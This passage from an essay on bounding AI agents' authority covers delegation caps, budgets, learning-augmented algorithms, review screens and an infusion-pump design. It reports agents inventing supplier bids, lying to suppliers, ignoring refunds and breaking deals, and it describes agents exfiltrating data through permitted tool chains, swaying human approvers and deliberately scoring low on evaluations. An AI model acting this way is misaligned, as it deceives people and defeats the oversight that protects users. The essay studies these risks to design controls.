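Holding the omitted attribute fixed prevents the loss. If software reserves 4 hours for complaints, the agent can only move hours between orders and packing. It settles on 4 hours for each, and both the objective and the true value rise by 0.29. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the omitted attributes stay constant and the proxy values the others correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. A looser limit also helps here. With at least 2 hours reserved for complaints,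 the agent ends with 5 hours for orders, 5 for packing and 2 for complaints, which is slightly better than the start.

This is a good argument for fixing some dimensions of a policy's action, but it works only if the designer knows which ones matter. If staff also spend time checking products for defects and nobody reserves those hours, the agent can take them for other work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the set of omitted attributes is presumably large and unknown. Fixing a setting also may not control the outcome, because the agent's other choices can affect it. For example, careless packing could double the complaints, and 4 hours would no longer be enough to handle them. The designer may also choose a bad value. If the time for complaints is fixed at 1 hour, the best the agent can do is 3.41.

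Having a person regularly update the objective can also work if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the concern to very capable agents. It gives conditions under which pursuing almost any fixed objective based on outcomes leads to catastrophe, while limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. In the shop, an agent that could move only two hours a day from their starting places might stop at the second row of the table. The right amount is hard to find because the objective rises in every row. Under the paper's conditions, random behaviour is also safe, which is plausible for an untrained robot that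 just falls over but less so for an agent with a tool that deletes a database.

Current models behave similarly when they run a simulated business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the benchmark scores agents by the money they have after a year of running vending machines, although the simulation also includes customers who demand refunds. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version. It ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, invented supplier bids and broke agreements with rival agents. A rival model in the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Code that automatically pays every valid refund would stop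 the agent from deciding whether to pay, but it wouldn't stop the agent from inventing bids.

### False statements in a permitted message

Andon Labs, which runs the benchmark, documented a similar lie by another model in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. An agent that buys stock has to write to suppliers, so a rule limiting whom it can contact would allow the message, as would a cap on the purchase price.

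A wider specification can help when the false claim is about something software can look up. The email tool could insert rival quotes from a database of real bids and keep the agent from writing its own figures. But the agent then couldn't negotiate over anything the template leaves out, and it could still mislead in any free text that remains.

Another option is to have a second language model read each message, but this is slower and the second model can also make mistakes. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that in simulated airline customer service, having a model read the whole conversation before every action that changed data added 74 percent to the running time. A gate made of fixed code took microseconds, but it can enforce only rules that code can evaluate.

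A human reviewer could catch the invented quote only if the screen also showed the real bids, and checking each email against them would take time. A daily limit on messages would reduce the number of suppliers the agent could mislead, but even one false message can do harm.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Reading an internal document and sending data to an outside server may each be fine on their own. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) points out that an agent with tools for both can send the document outside, even if each tool passes its own security check.

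Limits on sequences of actions work well when software can track the total. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. With no guard, an agent based on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the user's purpose only reduced this to 20. A guard that tracked total disclosure reduced it to zero and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. An agent based on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, so how often this happens depends on the model.

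The task is harder when software has to trace where information came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies full invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted, but the file contains invoice rows that the user did not allow the agent to send.

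Their monitor records which data went into each file and blocks a call that would break the user's restriction. In 120 runs with planted attacks, it reduced forbidden effects from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Many more legitimate tasks failed when the monitor's records were incomplete. Because it blocked every action it couldn't assess, only 77 percent succeeded.

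Hossain and colleagues also tested human review. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
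| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Giving reviewers better information more than halved the unsafe approvals but doubled the time per decision. Most of the improvement came from just showing the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, and there was no gain when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Real reviewers may do worse, since unsafe requests usually make up far less than half of requests and people get used to approving.

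Some violations can't be detected even from a complete record of one task. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers one free slot when the user has an ordinary meeting and a different one when the user has a confidential interview. The choice of slot depends on the secret, but an assistant that ignored the secret could have sent either message. A monitor that checks one run at a time must therefore either miss the violation or flag acceptable messages.

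Nine language models judged such cases step by step. Eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked a step in 3 of 30 trials. When the same models could compare both runs, eight of them recognised the violation every time. This comparison requires extra runs, and if the agent's choices are partly random, it gives only statistical evidence. Withholding the reasons from the assistant may be simpler, but then the assistant can't use them to help, for instance by leaving a gap after a difficult meeting.

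### Influence on the person who holds the rest

If a person controls the other dimensions, a policy may be able to change them by influencing that person. Suppose a refund agent has to send refunds above $100 to an employee for approval and writes the summary that the employee reads. If the summary omits that the customer has already received two refunds for the same item, the employee may approve a third. The agent can therefore influence a payment that it has no permission to make.

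In case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes models that steered a human coworker, coached a human proxy or altered records. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't measure how common it is.

People also approve harmful actions without being manipulated. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved or rejected each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

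The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who set them. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Widening the specification with rules therefore helps only if people are willing to commit to "never", which means giving up some actions they might want later.

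Asking more often can make review less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions ran without individual approval, and some users had chosen this setting to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

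*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending fewer actions to a reviewer can be safer. Suppose a tired reviewer who checks 100 actions a day catches half of the harmful ones. If software instead forwards only 10 actions, including 90 percent of the harmful ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 95 percent of the harmful actions it forwards, the reviewer catches about 86 percent of all the harmful actions. However, nobody reviews the harmful actions that the software misses. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for sending people only actions that are uncertain or have a high impact.

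A daily limit on requests would stop an agent from wearing a reviewer down, but it could delay legitimate work. Reviewers also need information that the agent didn't write. The monitor in the study by Hossain and colleagues builds its approval screen from recorded actions and never uses the agent's account of them. In the refund example, software could take the customer's earlier refunds directly from the payment records.

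An employee reviewing the agent's refund requests can make a wrong decision even with accurate information. A $500 daily cap on refunds would hold even if the employee approved every request, but a customer owed $600 would need someone to handle the refund outside the agent's system.

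## Choosing how much authority to give

If the shop raised its refund agent's daily cap from $500 to $5,000, fewer customers would wait for a person, but a bad agent could do ten times the damage. Two bodies of theory help with choosing such a limit. Economists study delegation to someone who is better informed but has different goals, and computer scientists study algorithms that use predictions of unknown quality.

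### A cap for a better-informed agent

Bengt Holmström, one of the economists behind the earlier contractor example, posed the delegation problem in the late 1970s. A principal, the person who delegates, chooses a set of permitted actions, and a better-informed agent picks one of them. No money changes hands. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe the basic version:

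- The best action for the principal, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The agent observes θ and the principal doesn't.
- If the agent takes action a, the principal loses (a − θ)².
- The agent would like the action to be θ + b. The number b is its bias.

For example, if the action is a fan speed, a policy whose reward includes comfort but not electricity use would run the fan faster than the building's owner wants, and b is the difference between the two speeds.

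With no limit, the agent always chooses θ + b and the principal loses b². If the principal fixes the action in advance, the best choice is 0.5, with an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083. A cap, c, is a compromise. While θ is below c − b, the agent gets its way and the loss is b². Above that, the agent chooses c and the loss is (c − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives

expected loss = (c − b)b² + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3

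The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. With this cap, the loss is b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with no limit | Loss with a fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

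At a bias of 0.3, a capped agent is still clearly better than a fixed action, but an unlimited agent is worse. At a bias of 0.5 or more, the agent would always choose the cap, so the principal may as well fix the action.

According to the general condition in Ball and Gao's *Benefiting from Bias* (2023), the best cap equals the average best action in the cases where the cap stops the agent. With b = 0.2, the cap stops the agent whenever θ is above 0.6, and θ averages 0.8 in those cases. The principal needs no lower limit because this agent only errs upward.

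A cap isn't the best form of limit for every agent. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single unbroken range of permitted actions is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In other cases, it can be better to forbid some actions in the middle of the range.

### Better information and different aims

Holmström's agent knows θ exactly, but a learned policy usually has to estimate it, and better information justifies giving the policy more authority. Suppose a policy has a bias of 0.2 and such poor information that its estimates are spread evenly over only 0.2 to 0.8. Ball and Gao's condition gives a best cap of 0.6, with an average loss of 0.076. If better sensors or more training made the estimates perfect, the best cap would rise to 0.8 and the loss would fall to 0.029.

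But if the same training also raised the bias to 0.4, the best cap would be 0.6 again and the loss would be 0.075, so the principal would have gained almost nothing from the policy's much greater knowledge. Tests of how well a model predicts or how many tasks it can complete measure only one of the two numbers that determine the cap.

Anesi and Seidmann prove that, at intermediate levels of bias, the principal does better with some less expert agent than with an equally biased expert. Suppose a policy with a bias of 0.2 can detect only whether θ is above or below 0.5, and is allowed two actions, 0.25 and 0.75. When θ is in the lower half, the policy's best estimate is 0.25 and its bias raises its preferred action to 0.45, which is still closer to 0.25 than to 0.75. It therefore picks the right action each time, and the average loss is 0.021. A perfectly informed policy with the same bias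 and the same two actions would choose 0.75 whenever θ was above 0.3, for an average loss of 0.041. Replacing the two-action restriction with the best cap would reduce that loss only to 0.029.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply the same squared-error model to AI agents whose bias and capability are both unknown. The designer first evaluates the agent and then decides which actions to permit, as AI companies do when they base deployment on test results. An agent can deliberately score below its ability on a test, but not above it.

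This asymmetry helps the designer if more capable models are less biased. The designer can then reserve the widest permissions for models that pass the hardest tests, and does as well as if they knew each model's capability and bias. If more capable models are more biased, the designer would want to give them narrower permissions, but a capable model can avoid this by deliberately scoring lower on the tests. The best the designer can do then is to offer every model the same permitted actions, regardless of its test results.

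Ball and Gao drop the assumption that the agent already knows the best action. Their agent has to make an effort to find it, and has less reason to do so if it has little control over the decision. The best set of permitted actions can then exclude the action the agent would choose without investigating, along with those close to it. Similarly, a shop whose agent is rewarded for speed might remove the option of refunding half the price if the agent could choose it for every complaint without reading the order.

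### When the bias or the conditions are unknown

The formula assumes that b, the policy's bias, is known, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls unrealistic for AI systems. Engineers can estimate the bias by comparing the policy's choices with those of experts, but only in cases where experts can work out the best action.

A cap can still work well when the principal doesn't know how biased the agent is. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) considers a principal who knows only how likely each level of bias is. The principal could offer a choice of permitted ranges, hoping that more and less biased agents would choose different ones. With squared-error losses, offering a choice doesn't help, and one cap for everyone is best.

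If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best common cap is 1 − √((0.1² + 0.3²)/2), or about 0.78. This is slightly below the 0.8 that would be best for the average bias of 0.2, because large biases do disproportionate harm. The expected loss is 0.033, compared with 0.031 if the principal knew each agent's bias and set the cap to match. Not knowing the direction of the bias need not add much loss either. If a policy might lean by 0.2 either way, a range from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a loss of 0.029 whichever way it leans.

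Tanner's result still depends on a trustworthy list of possible biases. If the true bias is 0.6 and the list stops at 0.3, the policy will choose the cap of 0.78 whenever θ is above 0.18. The average loss will then be about 0.14, compared with 0.083 for the best fixed action.

The formula also assumes that the principal knows how often each value of θ occurs. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) drops this assumption and looks for the rule with the best guarantee across all possible distributions. That rule sometimes picks the action at random, which would be hard to defend in a hospital, for example. The ordinary cap also provides a guarantee. With a cap of 1 − b, the loss never exceeds b² for any θ between 0 and 1, even if high values become more common. The guarantee fails if conditions change enough to move θ outside this range. At θ = 1.5, an agent capped at 0.8 causes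 a loss of 0.49.

### Several decisions at once

When an agent makes many similar decisions, the principal can limit their sum. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) gives the example of a school that suspects a teacher of generous marking. The school can allow any grades as long as the class average is 3.0.

Suppose an agent makes N decisions and wants each action to be higher by the same b. If the actions must add up to a fixed total, raising one means lowering another. The agent's best choice is then

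action i = θᵢ + (total − sum of all θ)/N

The bias b no longer appears in the formula, so the agent divides the total just as the principal would, however large b is. With the total set to N/2, the average loss per decision is 1/(12N), or 0.042 for two decisions, 0.028 for three and 0.008 for ten. For an agent with a bias of 0.2, a fixed total gives a lower average loss than separate caps once there are at least three decisions, and the principal doesn't need to know the bias. Frankel proves that a fixed total gives the best guarantee against an unknown constant bias.

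According to *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016), a principal who knows the agent's constant biases can do better with a ceiling on the weighted average than with a fixed total. The ceiling lets the agent use less than the full amount.

A budget does not correct a bias that differs between decisions. If an agent wants the first of two actions to be 0.2 too high and the second 0.2 too low, it can have both without changing the total. Similarly, a refund agent can favour some customers over others while staying within its daily budget. Delegating to such an agent may still be useful. *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions* (Koessler and Martimort, 2012) finds that delegation always has some value when the conflict differs between two dimensions, because the principal can use the gap between the two decisions to draw out information. With a single decision, delegation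 has no value once the bias reaches 0.5.

The benefit of linking decisions also depends on stable conditions. If ten rooms normally need different amounts of heat, a fixed total of 5 works well. On a very cold day, all ten may need 1 but get only 0.5, for a squared-error loss of 0.25 per room. Separate caps of 0.8 would have kept the loss at 0.04. McGovern and colleagues prove that linking the dimensions does not improve the best worst-case guarantee when they are suitably similar and nobody knows how the needs are distributed or correlated.

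### Using predictions that may be wrong

The second body of theory makes no assumptions about a policy's aims and treats the policy's output as a prediction that may be excellent or worthless. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) illustrates this with the ski-rental problem.

Suppose skis cost $20 a day to rent or $200 to buy, and a skier doesn't know how long the season will last. Renting throughout is cheaper if the season lasts less than ten days, and buying at once is cheaper if it lasts more than ten. Without a prediction, the skier can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. This costs at most $380, and never more than twice the lowest possible cost. No fixed rule of this kind can guarantee a single multiple lower than two for every price of skis.

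Now a learned model predicts the length of the season. A skier who trusts it completely buys skis on the first day if it predicts at least ten days, and otherwise rents every day. If the model predicts five days and the season lasts 100, the skier pays $2,000 in rent instead of $200 to buy.

Kumar and colleagues limit the prediction's influence with a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust. If the model predicts a long season, the skier buys on day 10λ. If it predicts a short one, the skier waits until day 10/λ to buy. The skier then pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if the prediction is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that cost however wrong it is.

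| Trust in the prediction | Day of purchase, long / short season predicted | Limit if right | Limit if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, λ = 1 | 10 / 10 | 2 times | 2 times |
| λ = 0.5 | 5 / 20 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| λ = 0.2 | 2 / 50 | 1.2 times | 6 times |
| Complete | 1 / never | Best cost | No limit |

With λ = 0.5, a skier whose model predicts a long season rents for four days and then buys, spending $280 in total. Buying on the first day would have cost $200 if the prediction is correct, and renting every day would have cost $100 if the season ends on day 5. If the model wrongly predicts a short season, the skier may rent for 19 days and then buy, spending $580 when buying on the first day would have cost $200.

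Authority here is split between a fixed rule and the model. The rule sets two possible dates for the skier to buy, day 5 and day 20, and the model only chooses between them. The skier therefore pays at most three times the best possible cost, whatever model is used.

Trusting the model more weakens the protection against its errors. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that Wei and Zhang proved in 2020 that, for rules that don't use chance, neither limit can improve without the other getting worse. If the skier picks the purchase day at random in a particular way, the limits for λ = 0.5 fall to about 1.27 and 2.54 on average when skis are expensive relative to rental. The trade-off remains, and *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves that there is a similar one when the model predicts the probability of each season length.

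To choose λ, a designer needs some idea of how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability p, and every season is as costly as the limits allow, the average cost is

(1 − p)(1 + λ) + p(1 + 1/λ)

times the best cost. This is lowest when λ = √(p/(1 − p)). A value of 0.5 suits a model that is wrong one time in five. If the model is wrong half the time, λ should be 1, which means ignoring it. A bad estimate of p makes the skier pay more on average, but the limit of 1 + 1/λ still holds.

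### What to ask about each dimension

Both theories compare the policy with a fixed rule, so a designer should first find out how good that rule is. In the delegation problem, the best fixed action loses 0.083 because the principal knows nothing about θ. If a simple controller can read a sensor and lose only 0.02, it does better than a policy with a bias of 0.2 under the cap of 0.8. Replacing the controller with that policy would then increase the loss, even if the policy performs well on other tasks.

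The designer also has to know how bad each kind of error is and whether it is reversible. A skier who rents for one day too many loses $20 and can still buy tomorrow, but a purchase is final. Squared error penalizes actions that are too high and too low equally, which is often wrong. If an action that is too high is k times as bad as one that is too low by the same amount, the best cap becomes 1 − b√k. With b = 0.2 and k = 4, the cap falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The average loss is then 0.096 with the cap, 0.148 with the best fixed action and 0.160 with no limit. The unlimited policy, which was much better than the fixed action when both errors counted equally, is now worse.

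Authority can be wider where software or a person can catch a bad action before it does harm, but the check has to apply to each individual action. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows how a check on totals can fail. Suppose 40 percent of patients need a risky treatment, and some attribute separates them exactly from the 60 percent who don't. A misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known total, since two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent. Doctors who rely on the report will treat all the patients who don't need treatment and leave the rest untreated.

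Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If 25 percent of patients need treatment and the AI receives only an attribute that singles out 1 percent of them, it can cause at most that 1 percent to get the wrong treatment. The limit also means that an aligned AI can help only that 1 percent.

Finally, the designer should consider how strongly the dimension is coupled to others, since coupling can make a limit on one variable useless. If the coupling is strong, the designer can limit the joint outcome, as a budget does, or let one controller set both variables.

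### An infusion pump

One example is a hospital pump that delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein. Too little leaves the patient in pain, and too much can stop their breathing. A learned controller reads the patient's vital signs and pain reports and proposes a new rate every few minutes. The numbers below are invented.

| Dimension | Quality of the fixed rule | Effect of an error | Controller's authority |
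|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and concentration | Good: a prescription and a barcode check | Possibly fatal | None |
| Infusion rate | Poor: patients' needs differ widely | Pain if too low, slow breathing if too high | 0 to 6 units an hour |
| Amount of drug in the body | Fair: code can estimate it from past doses | Dangerous build-up | Up to an estimated 40 units |
| Alarm limits and off switch | Good: the same limits suit most patients | A nurse doesn't learn of an emergency | None |

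The controller must not be able to set the concentration, because the dose delivered each hour is the concentration times the flow rate. If the bag holds a solution twice as strong as the pump assumes, a limit of 6 units an hour allows 12.

Suppose patients need a rate of anywhere from 0 to 10 units an hour, and the controller tends to give 2 too many because its training reward gave too little weight to slow breathing. This is the delegation problem with b = 0.2. If the hospital counts an overdose as four times as bad as an underdose of the same size, the cap is 6 units an hour. If tests show only that the excess is equally likely to be 1 or 3 units, the cap falls to about 5.5. A nurse or doctor sets the rate for patients who need more than the cap.

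A cap on the rate doesn't limit how much of the drug builds up. If the body clears 20 percent of the drug each hour, a steady 6 units an hour leads to a level of 6/0.2 = 30 units. In a patient who clears only 10 percent, the level would approach 60. If levels above 40 are dangerous, lowering the cap to 4 units an hour would protect this patient but leave many others in pain. Fixed code can instead estimate the level from past doses, assuming 10 percent clearance for everyone, and refuse any dose that would take it above 40. The controller can then give 6 units an hour for about ten hours before the code reduces the rate toward 4.

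The worst possible controller could give 6 units an hour to a patient who needs none, but the level would stay at or below 40 as long as the patient clears at least 10 percent an hour. Clearance may drop below that if the patient's kidneys fail, so the pump also needs a separate breathing monitor that stops the infusion and calls a nurse. The nurse is needed because, even at 10 percent clearance, the level takes more than six hours to halve after the pump stops.

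The worst controller could also give nothing and leave the patient in pain. Nurses can detect this by asking the patient and correct it by setting the rate themselves, so a lower limit isn't essential. A drug that maintains blood pressure would need one, because a sudden stop could be fatal.

The hospital could first let the controller depart from the standard rate only for the 5 percent of patients whom that rate serves worst. By Fudenberg and Liang's reasoning, this limits how many patients the controller can harm while doctors measure its bias.

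These limits hold only for the patients they were designed for. If the hospital moves the pump to a children's ward where nobody needs more than 2 units an hour, a cap of 6 allows three times the largest dose any child needs. The limit of 40 would also be wrong, because the danger level would be lower. The code should require a nurse to enter the patient's weight and should compute both limits from it. Retraining the controller can also change the bias, so a new version needs new measurements before it gets the old cap, even if it predicts patients' needs more accurately.
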